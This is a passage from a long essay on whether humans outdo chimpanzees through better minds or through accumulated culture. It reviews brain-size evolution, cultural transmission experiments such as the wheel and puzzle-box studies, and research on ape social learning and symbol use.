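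Arithmetic supports his claim about speed. If average brain volume had risen by 0.1 per cent in each generation, a chimpanzee-sized brain would have reached human size in about 1,200 generations, or 30,000 years. The real increase took up to 200 times as long.

Genetic research also offers some support for the idea that brain size is easy to change. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* proposes that small changes in gene regulation may have contributed to the large human brain by prolonging growth before birth. It cites experiments on organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory, in which human cells that produce neurons spend longer in one part of cell division than chimpanzee cells do. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* instead emphasises extra copies of a particular DNA sequence. Both are hypotheses, and neither establishes how fast a brain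 could have grown.

But a larger brain must also be useful enough to justify the extra energy it needs. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Yong (2012), in *Q: Why don't apes have bigger brains?*, describes research by Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, who concluded that apes cannot eat enough to fuel bigger brains. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors may have overcome this limit. If so, brains may have stayed small for so long because food was scarce, even if a larger ape brain would have worked well. The slow pace of brain growth is therefore weak evidence that the way the brain works had to change first.

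Yudkowsky next considers what happens when a brain becomes more efficient. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking brings no benefit, perhaps because the animal can already outwit the deer it hunts, selection should favour a smaller brain. The brains of human ancestors grew instead, so he infers that extra thinking remained beneficial. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can lead people to spend more on lighting because each unit of light costs less.

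This step relies on the previous one because fossils show how large brains were, but not how efficient they were. Food that took less effort to obtain could have led to larger brains just as better thinking could, in the same way that cheaper electricity can increase spending on light. In either case, larger brains must have brought some benefit, or selection would not have kept organs that use so much energy. The 2025 dispute over neuron counts does not affect this conclusion, which depends on volume and energy. But the benefit could have come from outwitting rivals rather than from technology, and it did not keep brains growing indefinitely. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and average human brain volume has fallen since the Pleistocene. Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains, but leaves open whether more neurons stopped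 improving thought or better thought stopped leading to more children.

### Whether a new design is needed

If capacity is enough, apes already have the right architecture, and human thought requires only a larger version of it. Cantlon and Piantadosi see a parallel in machine learning. In speech recognition, chess and computer vision, general methods with more computing power overtook systems that engineers had built around expert knowledge. Some abilities appeared only in networks with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. However, larger networks usually also learn from more data, so their success is not evidence that size alone is enough.

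If Yudkowsky is right, enlarging a chimpanzee's brain would achieve little unless its design changed too. He also thinks each kind of change makes the other more valuable. An improvement in design is worth more in a large brain, just as a 1% saving is worth more to a large company. In a spider-sized brain, the same improvement might bring too little benefit for natural selection to spread it. Size and design may therefore have advanced together, in which case we can't tell from human evolution whether either would have been enough alone.

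On the capacity view, time alone would not help chimpanzees, because the room in their memory would stay the same unless their genes changed. But each item in memory can be made to hold more. The word "aunt" packs several family relations into one, so a person can think about an aunt without working through them. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that symbols help chimpanzees in the same way, because chimpanzees trained with tokens for "same" and "different" find it easier to reason about relations between relations. But people gave the chimpanzees those tokens and taught them what they meant.

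## The view that accumulated culture made the difference

On the cultural view, humans are in much the same position as the chimpanzees with their tokens, because nearly everything that makes a person look clever came from somebody else. An engineer who designs a kiln, for example, uses numbers, steel and the idea of a kiln, all of which other people invented.

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue for this view against researchers such as the psychologists Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who think that humans thrive in so many places because each person can improvise. These researchers say that people reason about cause and effect, devise tools and traps as they need them, and save effort by learning from one another. Boyd and colleagues grant that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding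 other minds, but they deny that this is enough to explain how humans thrive in so many places. They argue that people know far more than any one person could discover in a lifetime, and that much of what people do works even though they don't know why.

### What nobody could work out alone

Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. Winter months there average between −25 and −35 °C, and no trees grow. Within weeks, a newcomer would need most of the techniques that the Central Inuit used to live in this region. They made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed with bone needles that left holes narrower than the thread, and they burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks. Because they lacked springy wood, they built short bows from driftwood, horn and antler,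 and lashed a web of sinew to the back, where a bow stretches and is most likely to break.

Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit had raised children in the region for at least 700 years. Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Inuit and about two years to work out how to survive there. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the same island. He sought out the local Netsilik Inuit and learned from them to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

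Franklin's voyage is imperfect evidence, because lead from the food tins may have weakened the men, and 129 people are harder to feed than a small hunting band. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better case, because they were used to living in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears and bows. The survivors remembered these tools and had good reason to want them, but for about 40 years they could not work out how to make them. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. Henrich has modelled a similar loss in Tasmania as an effect of population size.

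Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) adds cases in which individual reasoning would do harm. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains why nobody can easily check the recipe. Cyanide at levels too low to taste does serious damage over many years, so a sensible cook who dropped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong. The practice protects people only if they follow it without evidence that it works.

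The late arrival of farming and factories, which Vinding stresses when criticising the analogy with AI, also supports the view that accumulated culture made the difference. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with limited minds and no cultural learning. Small genetic changes may have contributed to the start of farming, but they can't explain factories, which appeared and spread across much of the world in about ten generations.

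### How culture accumulates

Tomasello's image of the ratchet depends on learning by watching others. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, explain this with an early hominid who learns to knock useful flakes off a stone. Her companions spend time near her and the stones, so some of them discover flaking for themselves. The habit can last for generations this way, but if she finds a better method, it is lost when she dies, because every learner starts from nothing. If her companions can learn the method by watching her, they can keep it and improve on it.

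Learners also gain by choosing whom to copy. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people copied prestigious individuals only when prestige was a sign of success and they couldn't see the success directly. Such choices let a good method spread even if nobody can explain why it works.

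Improvements can build up from copying mistakes. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, gives the example of the violin. Over several centuries, the sound holes of its ancestors changed from circles to f-shapes, which made them twice as efficient at radiating sound. The pace of change is consistent with small copying errors and a preference for louder instruments. Makers may also have experimented on purpose, but they didn't need a theory of acoustics to improve the design.

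Recombination increases the number of tools a population can make. Glue is of little use by itself, but people who have wooden spears and sharp stones can use it to fix a point to a shaft. People can also apply one principle to unrelated tools. Storing energy in something springy led to bows, spring traps and stringed instruments, and Derex notes that Aboriginal Australians, who never discovered the principle, had none of the three.

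As knowledge grows, each generation needs longer to learn it, and learning could eventually take a whole lifetime, leaving no time for improvements. Specialisation gets around this limit. In an analysis of Hollywood films that Derex cites, the average crew grew from about 8 people in the 1910s to about 604 in the 2000s, and the number of different jobs from about 7 to 283. Specialisation may have begun very long ago. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) describes hunter-gatherers who divide up tasks, live with people they are not related to and move often between camps, so that ideas travel through a network much larger than one band.

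The last step in Henrich's account is genetic. Once a group has plenty of know-how, individuals who learn it well have more surviving children. Their descendants can hold more know-how, which makes learning more valuable still. Larger brains may therefore have been worth the energy they used because they helped people learn what others knew. On this view, culture changed the human mind itself, so humans differ from other apes in more than what they have learned.

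### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Boyd, published a test of whether a device can improve without its makers understanding it any better. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a one-metre track. Each spoke carried a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. Two things affect the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily when the weights are near the axle, and it starts faster when they are placed unevenly so that its centre of mass begins high and forward.

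French university students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel travel faster along a track, and saw the previous student's last two arrangements of the wheel and their speeds. On their final attempts, the first students averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the track, and the fifth students averaged 145.7, or under 25 seconds. The best possible speed was about 154. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. The first students averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth students 4.47.

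In 14 more chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood the other less well than students who inherited no theory. They mostly tried arrangements that fitted the theory, and so never saw the other factor's effect.

A team in Lyon led by the psychologist François Osiurak objected to the test of understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that the test offered three answers for each pair of wheels (the first, the second or no difference), and that "no difference" was always wrong. Students who expected the three answers to be equally common would have lost marks however well they understood the wheels. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. In the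 team's chains, understanding rose along with wheel speed.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the task with 90 people in 18 chains. Wheel speed rose again. It was unrelated to scores on the test of paired wheels but was related to the quality of the written theories, which rose by about 0.4 points per generation, on a four-point scale, over the first four generations. The researchers conclude that the original test measured the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

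The stronger claim from 2019, that understanding stays flat while technology improves, therefore looks doubtful. The weaker claim, that people can get close to the best wheel with a partial or mistaken theory, still stands. But the students in Lille brought useful intuitions with them, since they tended to place the weights in arrangements that start quickly rather than at random. The experiment can show that a chain of people doesn't need an explicit theory to improve the wheel, but not whether a chain of chimpanzees would make any progress.

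Copying what works can also fail to bring improvement, because trial and error works only on the options that people are willing to try. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026), 480 people fed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, the cheapest kind. When all the plants were grey, scores rose by about 17 points per generation. When the plants were coloured, many people matched the nutrients to the colours of the flowers, and even mixed red and blue for the purple ones. This cost about five times as much as the best solution, and the chains of participants showed no significant improvement over four generations.

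### One long life against several short ones

In 2024, Derex and colleagues reported an experiment that bears on the difference between thinking time and cultural time. They had 570 students play a game in which players made tools from simple materials, used those tools to make better ones, and carved valuable totem poles with the best. Some students played in chains of four, for 25 minutes each, and inherited the previous player's recipes. Others played alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days. The lone players did much better than the chains.

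The lone players had kept their skill as well as their recipes. After three sessions, they needed about 3.2 minutes to remake what they already had, while the newcomers in a chain needed 8.7 minutes. Lone players also remembered which combinations had failed, information that the game did not pass on to newcomers.

So culture achieves nothing that a single person couldn't achieve with enough time, at least in a game small enough for one person to master. Its advantage is that knowledge can outlive the people who discovered it. This partly supports Yudkowsky's ranking of speed above quantity, since a human who lived for thousands of years might accumulate a lot of knowledge alone, up to the limits of one memory. It is also consistent with Boyd and colleagues' claim, which is about what people can discover in ordinary lifetimes.

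### What the million-year argument confounds

A lone human does not build factories either. Whether a population has factories depends on both the minds of its members and the knowledge they inherit. Industrial societies differ from wild chimpanzees in both, so comparing them cannot show which difference produced the factories, a problem statisticians call *confounding*.

| | Little inherited technique | A long history of technique |
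|---|---|---|
| Human minds | No factories | Factories |
| Chimpanzee minds | No factories | Never observed |

The million-year argument compares chimpanzees with little accumulated culture (the bottom left of the table) to humans with a great deal of it (the top right). Minds are roughly the same along the top row, so the whole difference there comes from history. Isolating the effect of the mind would require comparing humans and chimpanzees in the right-hand column, but the chimpanzee entry is missing because no population of chimpanzees has ever inherited the equivalent of even the Inuit tool kit.

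The left-hand column's comparison of a lone human with a lone chimpanzee also has a weakness. Neither could build a factory, but neither could a lone pigeon, because factories are too hard a test for any individual. Their shared failure therefore doesn't show that their minds are equal. Nor has anyone seen a human with no inherited technique, since even Franklin's sailors had ships and books. The objection means that the absence of chimpanzee factories isn't evidence that the two minds differ in kind, but it leaves open how much they differ.

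### Why apes have no such history

Defenders of the million-year argument can fairly reply that luck does not explain why humans have a history of technique and chimpanzees do not. Both lineages have had the same six million years, and chimpanzees have lived in groups with tools all around them. If time and company were enough, chimpanzees would have such a history too. They may lack one because their minds cannot produce it.

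In 1996 Boyd and Richerson accepted that cumulative cultural change seems to require a special capacity, "probably psychological", that cleverness and social life do not supply. Their example is the capuchin monkey, which is clever, uses tools and lives in groups, yet seems not to learn new behaviour by watching. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, reports that researchers in this tradition call the problem "Why not baboons?" and look for part of the answer in evolved ways of learning from others.

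Henrich and Tennie, in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, accept that chimpanzees learn socially but argue that apes copy much less accurately than toddlers, which keeps their culture from accumulating. They add that "a little imitation is the same as no imitation in many situations", because a skill disappears if too few individuals pick it up. On this account, a difference of degree in copying, not necessarily a large one, could explain why one species accumulates culture and another does not.

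Boyd and Richerson also explain why natural selection might leave a species just short of what it needs. Suppose that an individual has a chance δ of learning a skill alone, and that a few individuals are born able to learn it by watching. Each of them observes n others. If watching and working it out take the same effort, the new ability spreads only when:

(1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) × (1 − γ) × (1 − δ) × D > K

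Here D is the benefit of the skill, K is the disadvantage of having the ability, and γ is the chance that the environment has changed and made the skill useless. The first factor is the chance that at least one of the n others has the skill. With n = 10 and γ = 0.1, if one individual in ten can learn the skill alone, the left side is about 0.53 D, so the ability spreads even if K is half of D. If only one in a thousand can, the left side falls to about 0.009 D. The skills most worth copying are the ones that almost nobody has yet, so the first good imitators have almost nobody to copy. Once the skill is common, the first factor is close to 1 and the left side easily exceeds K. Boyd and Richerson reach the same conclusion with a second model, in which behaviour improves by steps instead of depending on a single skill.

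Six million years without cumulative culture are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. A lineage could stay close to cumulative culture for that long because the first steps towards it brought no benefit. The reply shows that chimpanzees lack something humans have, but not that what they lack is a kind of thought.

Individual intelligence still matters in this account, because δ measures what animals can find out for themselves. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* makes the related point that a species below a certain level of individual capacity may fail to evolve social learning, because its members do nothing reliable enough to be worth copying. Henrich suggests that human ancestors got past this barrier because life on the ground freed their hands and pushed them into larger groups for safety from predators, which gave them more tools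 to find and more toolmakers to watch. He calls this speculative. Human ancestors may also have passed the barrier more than once. In Joseph Noel Walker's interview *How Ice Age Climate Chaos Made Humans Cultural Animals*, Boyd suggests that early hominids may have developed small pockets of technology that lasted for a while and then vanished.

### Refining an effect and finding a new one

Better copying may still not be enough to produce a factory. Derex divides cumulative culture into two processes. In Type I, people refine a tool that exploits a fixed set of natural effects, such as the way a heavy stone crushes a nut. In Type II, they start using an effect they hadn't used before.

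He illustrates the difference with the crude spears that some chimpanzees make by biting the ends of branches and use to hunt small primates called bushbabies. If sharper spears helped them and they could copy one another as well as humans do, then over the generations they would find better ways to bite and combine the best of them. Progress would then stop, because even the most skilled biting leaves wood fibres crushed and damp. To go further, they would have to cut the wood with a sharp stone. They could then refine the cutting until the tip became so fine that it broke, and they would need another new method, such as hardening the wood in a fire.

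The wheel experiment tested only the first process. The weights and spokes never changed, and a beginner could have found the best of the 20,736 arrangements by luck. Derex says that experimenters, himself included, have concentrated almost entirely on tasks of this type. Their results are good evidence that a population can refine a technique without fully understanding it, but they provide little evidence about how people came to build a kiln.

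Some new effects arise by accident. Chimpanzees that crack nuts with stones sometimes accidentally break off sharp flakes, and one of them might find a use for an edge. An animal can also add one rewarding step to another, for example by learning first to hit a nut with a stone and later to rest it on something hard. Derex thinks ordinary learning by reward can achieve this much. But for this process to continue indefinitely, every advance would have to be one that an animal could discover by luck and that brought an immediate reward.

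Many steps in making something useful bring no immediate benefit, such as stacking wood for next year's kiln. Any ape can notice that a bent branch springs back, but the branch brings no food until somebody combines it with a string and an arrow. Derex thinks that making such a combination probably requires causal reasoning and the pursuit of long-term goals. People learning the technique need something similar, because they have to copy steps that bring no visible reward.

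Tomasello's own work gives understanding a further role. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, he and Cathal O'Madagain discuss manioc and the wheel, and reply that copying a technique without knowing why it works succeeds only while circumstances stay the same. If the usual material runs out, a person who knows why the technique works can adapt it. The Inuit bow may be an example, since its makers had neither springy wood nor a glue that held in the cold. But the design may equally have come from many failed bows, and we can't tell which from the finished object.

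Not every member of a population needs to reason in this way. One inventor in a generation may be enough if the others copy well, which is how most people can use technology they could not have invented. But without any such inventors, a population that copies well can improve its technology only through lucky accidents. Derex's chimpanzees could copy perfectly for a million years and still sharpen their spears with their teeth if none of them ever found a use for a sharp stone.

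## What apes learn when they are taught

Experimenters can give chimpanzees some things that wild populations lack, such as a working technique, a skilled companion to watch or a patient teacher. How much the chimpanzees then learn, and whether they can apply it to new materials, helps to show whether they have a weak form of a human ability or none at all.

### The same tests for apes and toddlers

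Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared apes and children before any teaching. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes, while the social tasks covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what somebody sees or intends.

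| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Getting food with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Choosing a tool that will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communicating | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans do not simply have more general intelligence, because that should have raised both the physical and the social scores. They propose that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which appear early and let children learn everything else.

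This counts against the view that humans have more of the same intelligence, but not decisively. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. If a toddler already equals a much older chimpanzee at physical tasks, a schoolchild should be well ahead, and the tests cannot show whether the later gains come from culture or from a maturing brain. The children also did better on three tasks that required them to judge causes before acting, such as locating food by the noise it made. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the special human ability may be a grasp of unseen causes, including other people's thoughts.

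Learning from a demonstration accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees in the overall social score. It had only three trials in the battery, but the score gives it the same weight as communicating and as following gaze and intentions.

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue that such comparisons are unfair to the apes. They liken the comparisons to the early intelligence tests of American army recruits, in which psychologists mistook unfamiliarity with English and American customs for low ability. Unlike the children, the apes sat in cages, and most had not grown up among people who point at things and hand them over.

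How apes were raised and how they are tested can change how they compare with children. In one experiment, apes did worse on average than children at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, but the two apes raised by people did about as well as the children. In another, about half of the one-year-olds pointed from where they were at toys less than two metres away, while apes always went up to food six metres away before gesturing. The experimenters took this as a sign that only humans understand what they have in common with a listener. When Leavens and colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at distances close to those used with the children, about half of the chimpanzees gestured from where they were.

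Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects, and boldness was unrelated to social scores. But being at ease with strangers doesn't give an ape years of practice with pointing. The battery may also be too coarse to separate species with different abilities. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons scored much like apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens.

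### A box with three stages

Humans ran Herrmann's tests, so the tests show little about what chimpanzees learn from one another. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested learning within groups using a puzzle box with a door that slid in three stages. Pushing the door gave access to a poor reward, pressing a button let it slide on to a better one, and turning a dial let it slide on to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and then grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly large and attractive stickers for children.

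After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none the third. Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached the third stage in only two and a half hours. In four more groups of chimpanzees, the experimenters trained one female to work all three stages, but the chance to watch her did not greatly help her companions.

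The children treated the box as a shared task. The experimenters counted 23 occasions when one child told another what to do, such as "push that button there", and 215 when a child gave away a sticker. Every child who reached the third stage had received instruction or a gift, or had mostly copied what others did. The chimpanzees and capuchins never gave food away voluntarily. Dean and colleagues found no sign that thieves, or dominant animals that kept others away, had held the apes back. They conclude that human culture accumulates because people teach, imitate and share.

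That conclusion needs a comparison with children working alone, which the experiment lacked. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* provides one, and reports that children can reach the final stage without any social support, on a box that four groups of chimpanzees could barely solve. Teaching and sharing may still have helped the children in the groups, but the gap between the species must partly come from differences in what individuals can work out alone.

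The rewards may have mattered too. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the researcher Victoria Horner questions whether the children would have been so relaxed if they had been working for sweets. She also thinks chimpanzees have the abilities for cumulative culture but take longer to invent a behaviour and need more demonstrations.

Chimpanzees can also be reluctant to replace a method that works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes chimpanzees that had learned a laborious way of getting a token out of a box and then saw a companion use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. When the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, most of those that watched a skilled companion did switch. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and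 colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 167 American children aged three to five. Most of those who had first learned an inefficient method switched to a better one after seeing it.

This reluctance would slow the growth of a culture but not stop it, since chimpanzees switch when the gain is large enough. But it does not explain why they failed with the three-stage box, because Dean's chimpanzees went on trying the buttons and dials after they had solved the first stage.

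### Whether apes only reinvent

Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020), in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, propose a stricter limit. A species' *zone of latent solutions* is the set of techniques that each member could work out alone under suitable conditions. On this hypothesis, ape cultures consist largely or entirely of such techniques. Apes still influence one another. For example, a chimpanzee that sees another cracking nuts may learn that nuts are food and that stones are worth picking up, but it works out the movements for itself. *Clarifying Misconceptions of the Zone of Latent Solutions Hypothesis* adds that latent solutions are not instincts, because they can depend on the environment and complex thought as well as on genes.

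If the hypothesis is right, chimpanzees can spread a discovery but can never accumulate techniques that no chimpanzee could invent alone. More time to learn from each other would only help them find the remaining techniques that one could.

Some ape techniques fit this description. Wild chimpanzees use sticks to scoop up algae, and *Spontaneous reoccurrence of "scooping", a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees* reports that captive ones started scooping with no one to copy. Whether nut cracking also fits is disputed. In the Nimba Mountains of Guinea, Koops and colleagues (2022) left stones and nuts for wild chimpanzees that did not crack nuts (*Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated*). In further experiments they offered an intact bunch of palm fruit, nuts that were already open, and a second species of nut. Parties of chimpanzees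 came 35 times and explored the materials 11 times, but never cracked a nut. According to Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use*, another community only six kilometres away cracks nuts with stones.

Tennie and Josep Call objected that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts, and may have been too old to learn. Koops, Biro and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate knowledge of wild chimpanzee behavior ('know-what') and field experimental protocols ('know-how')*, stand by their conclusion that nut cracking is not a latent solution. The evidence from captivity is mixed. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* reports that no chimpanzee in one group cracked nuts with tools, but it also describes an earlier experiment in which a chimpanzee called Mawa did. The researchers who ran that experiment suspected that Mawa had cracked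 nuts with tools before.

The Guinea experiment was too small to rule out that a rare chimpanzee could invent nut cracking, because only about 20 chimpanzees visited the sites. If one in 50 could work it out in the time available, there would be about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that none of the 20 would. Yet one inventor would be enough to start a tradition if the others could learn from it.

### Learning what nobody had found

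In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees could learn from an inventor. They worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. Each group got a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open, and put the ball in. When the drawer slid back, the box released peanuts.

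For three months, about 75 balls lay around each box, and no chimpanzee made it work. The chimpanzees clearly wanted the peanuts, since each group once broke off the lid and ate them. The experimenters then trained one adult female from each group, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch her during 39 two-hour sessions. Fourteen of the others learned to work the box.

Watching did not help every chimpanzee equally. Rachel saw nine successes before her first, and went on to work the box 926 times. Renate saw 406 and never managed it. On average, though, chimpanzees learned sooner if they had seen more. The researchers modelled this by comparing each animal's rate of learning with that of a similar animal that had seen nothing:

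relative rate = 1 + s × n

Here n is the number of successes the animal has seen, and s is the effect of each one. The lowest value of s consistent with the data was about 0.46, so seeing ten successes would make an animal learn at least 5.6 times as fast.

The second phase included a trained female, but the experimenters also moved the box to the mesh of the building and handed out the peanuts themselves. They had no group with the new arrangement but no demonstrator. The link between watching and learning makes it unlikely that the new arrangement explains the result, although the keenest chimpanzees may both have watched more and tried harder. The first phase also does not prove that no chimpanzee could invent the technique. If one in 25 could do so in three months, there would still be about a 7% chance that all 66 would fail.

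Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees can learn from others what they cannot easily find out alone, which the zone of latent solutions hypothesis seemed to rule out. The researchers leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the movements or mainly learned which objects mattered and where to put them. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate themselves*, van Leeuwen stresses that this is only one study and that humans are much more inclined than chimpanzees to learn from others.

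### Bees that pass the test

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in an animal with a far smaller brain. To open a box and reach sugar water, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then a red one. In three colonies without a demonstrator, no bee opened a box in 36 to 72 hours of access, spread over 12 or 24 days. Bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average, so this was ample time.

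Each demonstrator took about two days to train. They would not push the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged beside a demonstrator, and five learned the whole sequence without getting a reward for the blue tab.

The bees probably learned in a simple way. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, while others squeezed between them in one movement. None of the five bees paired with a demonstrator that pushed the tabs separately learned the task, but five of the ten paired with one that squeezed between them did. Observers often followed close behind the demonstrator, and an observer that followed a squeezing bee ended up making the same movement and finding the sugar. Bridges and colleagues point out that learning this way requires no imitation.

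An animal can therefore learn from others what it never finds out alone, and still have nothing like human culture. Wild bumblebees would have little chance to accumulate techniques, because most colonies in temperate regions die out each year and only inexperienced queens survive. The result also weakens the case that van Leeuwen's chimpanzees copied know-how in any demanding sense. They may have, but an animal can pass this kind of test without doing so.

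In both experiments, humans also invented the technique and trained the first animal to use it. The animals showed that they could spread a skill they had been taught, but they didn't show that they could improve it. Derex's chimpanzees, who copy perfectly but never think of using a sharp stone, would also pass this test.

Even perfect transmission can bring some improvement without new ideas. Claidière, Smith and colleagues trained 15 baboons to remember which four squares in a grid of 16 had turned red (*Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, 2014). A computer then gave each baboon's answers, including mistakes, to the next baboon as the patterns to remember. In six chains of 12 generations, the odds of success rose by about 16% per generation. The patterns became easier because more of them were connected shapes, which make up only 6.2% of all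 possible patterns.

The baboons could not see one another's answers, so they did not need to be good at social learning. But the patterns improved only by becoming easier to remember. A tool would improve in the same way only if the mistakes that made it easier to copy also made it work better, and there is no reason to expect that in general.

### Years of teaching

A few dozen hours with a skilled companion is far less than a human childhood. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* reviews research on apes that people have raised, taught symbols or trained to copy actions on request, and notes that researchers disagree about how much this experience changes an ape's mind. One theory is that it makes the ape's mental development more like a human's. *Learning from communication versus observation in great apes* cites evidence that apes raised by humans pay more attention to people and can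 respond to deliberate teaching.

Symbols seem to help apes judge relations between relations. In the matching task described earlier, an animal sees AA and has to choose BB over CD. *Language-naive chimpanzees judge relations between relations in a conceptual matching-to-sample task* (Thompson, Oden and Boysen, 1997) reports tests of three chimpanzees that had learned to associate tokens with relations or numbers but had no language training. The three chimpanzees matched the pairs about as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee with years of language training, even though the experimenters did not reward correct answers more than wrong ones.

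Penn and colleagues can reply that the animals matched only the amount of variety, but this doesn't explain why the tokens helped, since a chimpanzee can see variety without having a plastic shape that stands for it. The training may have taught the animals to pay attention to variety, or the tokens may have made a relation easier to keep in mind, as Cantlon and Piantadosi think. Either way, training with tokens brought out an ability that untrained chimpanzees rarely show.

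Numerals can have a similar effect. Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, offered chimpanzees two amounts of sweets and gave them whichever amount they did not point at. The chimpanzees kept pointing at the larger amount and getting the smaller one. When numerals replaced the sweets, the chimpanzees pointed at the smaller number, so they could evidently follow the rule when they weren't looking at the food.

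Number training also shows a limit of teaching. Matsuzawa (1985, *Use of numbers by a chimpanzee*) taught a chimpanzee called Ai to label up to six objects with the right numeral, and Ai later learned the numerals up to nine. Ai needed long, separate training for each new numeral. Children also learn the first few number words slowly, but they then grasp that each word in the list means one more than the last, so they don't need separate lessons on what eight or nine means. On this evidence, a chimpanzee might learn a label for thirty-seven, Yudkowsky's example of a concept that chimpanzees lack, but only as another separately trained label.

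In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), Terrace, Petitto and colleagues report that a chimpanzee called Nim learned about 125 signs. His strings of signs did not grow longer and more complex the way a child's sentences do, and he often repeated what his teachers had just signed. His upbringing may have been partly to blame, because he had many teachers and much of the teaching was drill.

Later projects relied less on drill. *A Cross-Species Study of Gesture and Its Role in Symbolic Development* describes a chimpanzee and a bonobo that grew up in Atlanta with people who spoke to them and used *lexigrams*, arbitrary symbols that stand for words. The apes had the symbols with them at home and on walks in the forest. Kanzi, a bonobo raised in the same research programme, first picked up lexigrams while researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother.

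Kanzi understood much more than he could express. In *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child*, Savage-Rumbaugh, Murphy and colleagues (1993) gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to guess what to do from habit. He carried out 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. So he had learned to make some use of word order, which is hard to explain as a collection of habits. But he was eight years old, and a human child of that age can tell stories and explain the rules of a game.

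### A taught toolmaker

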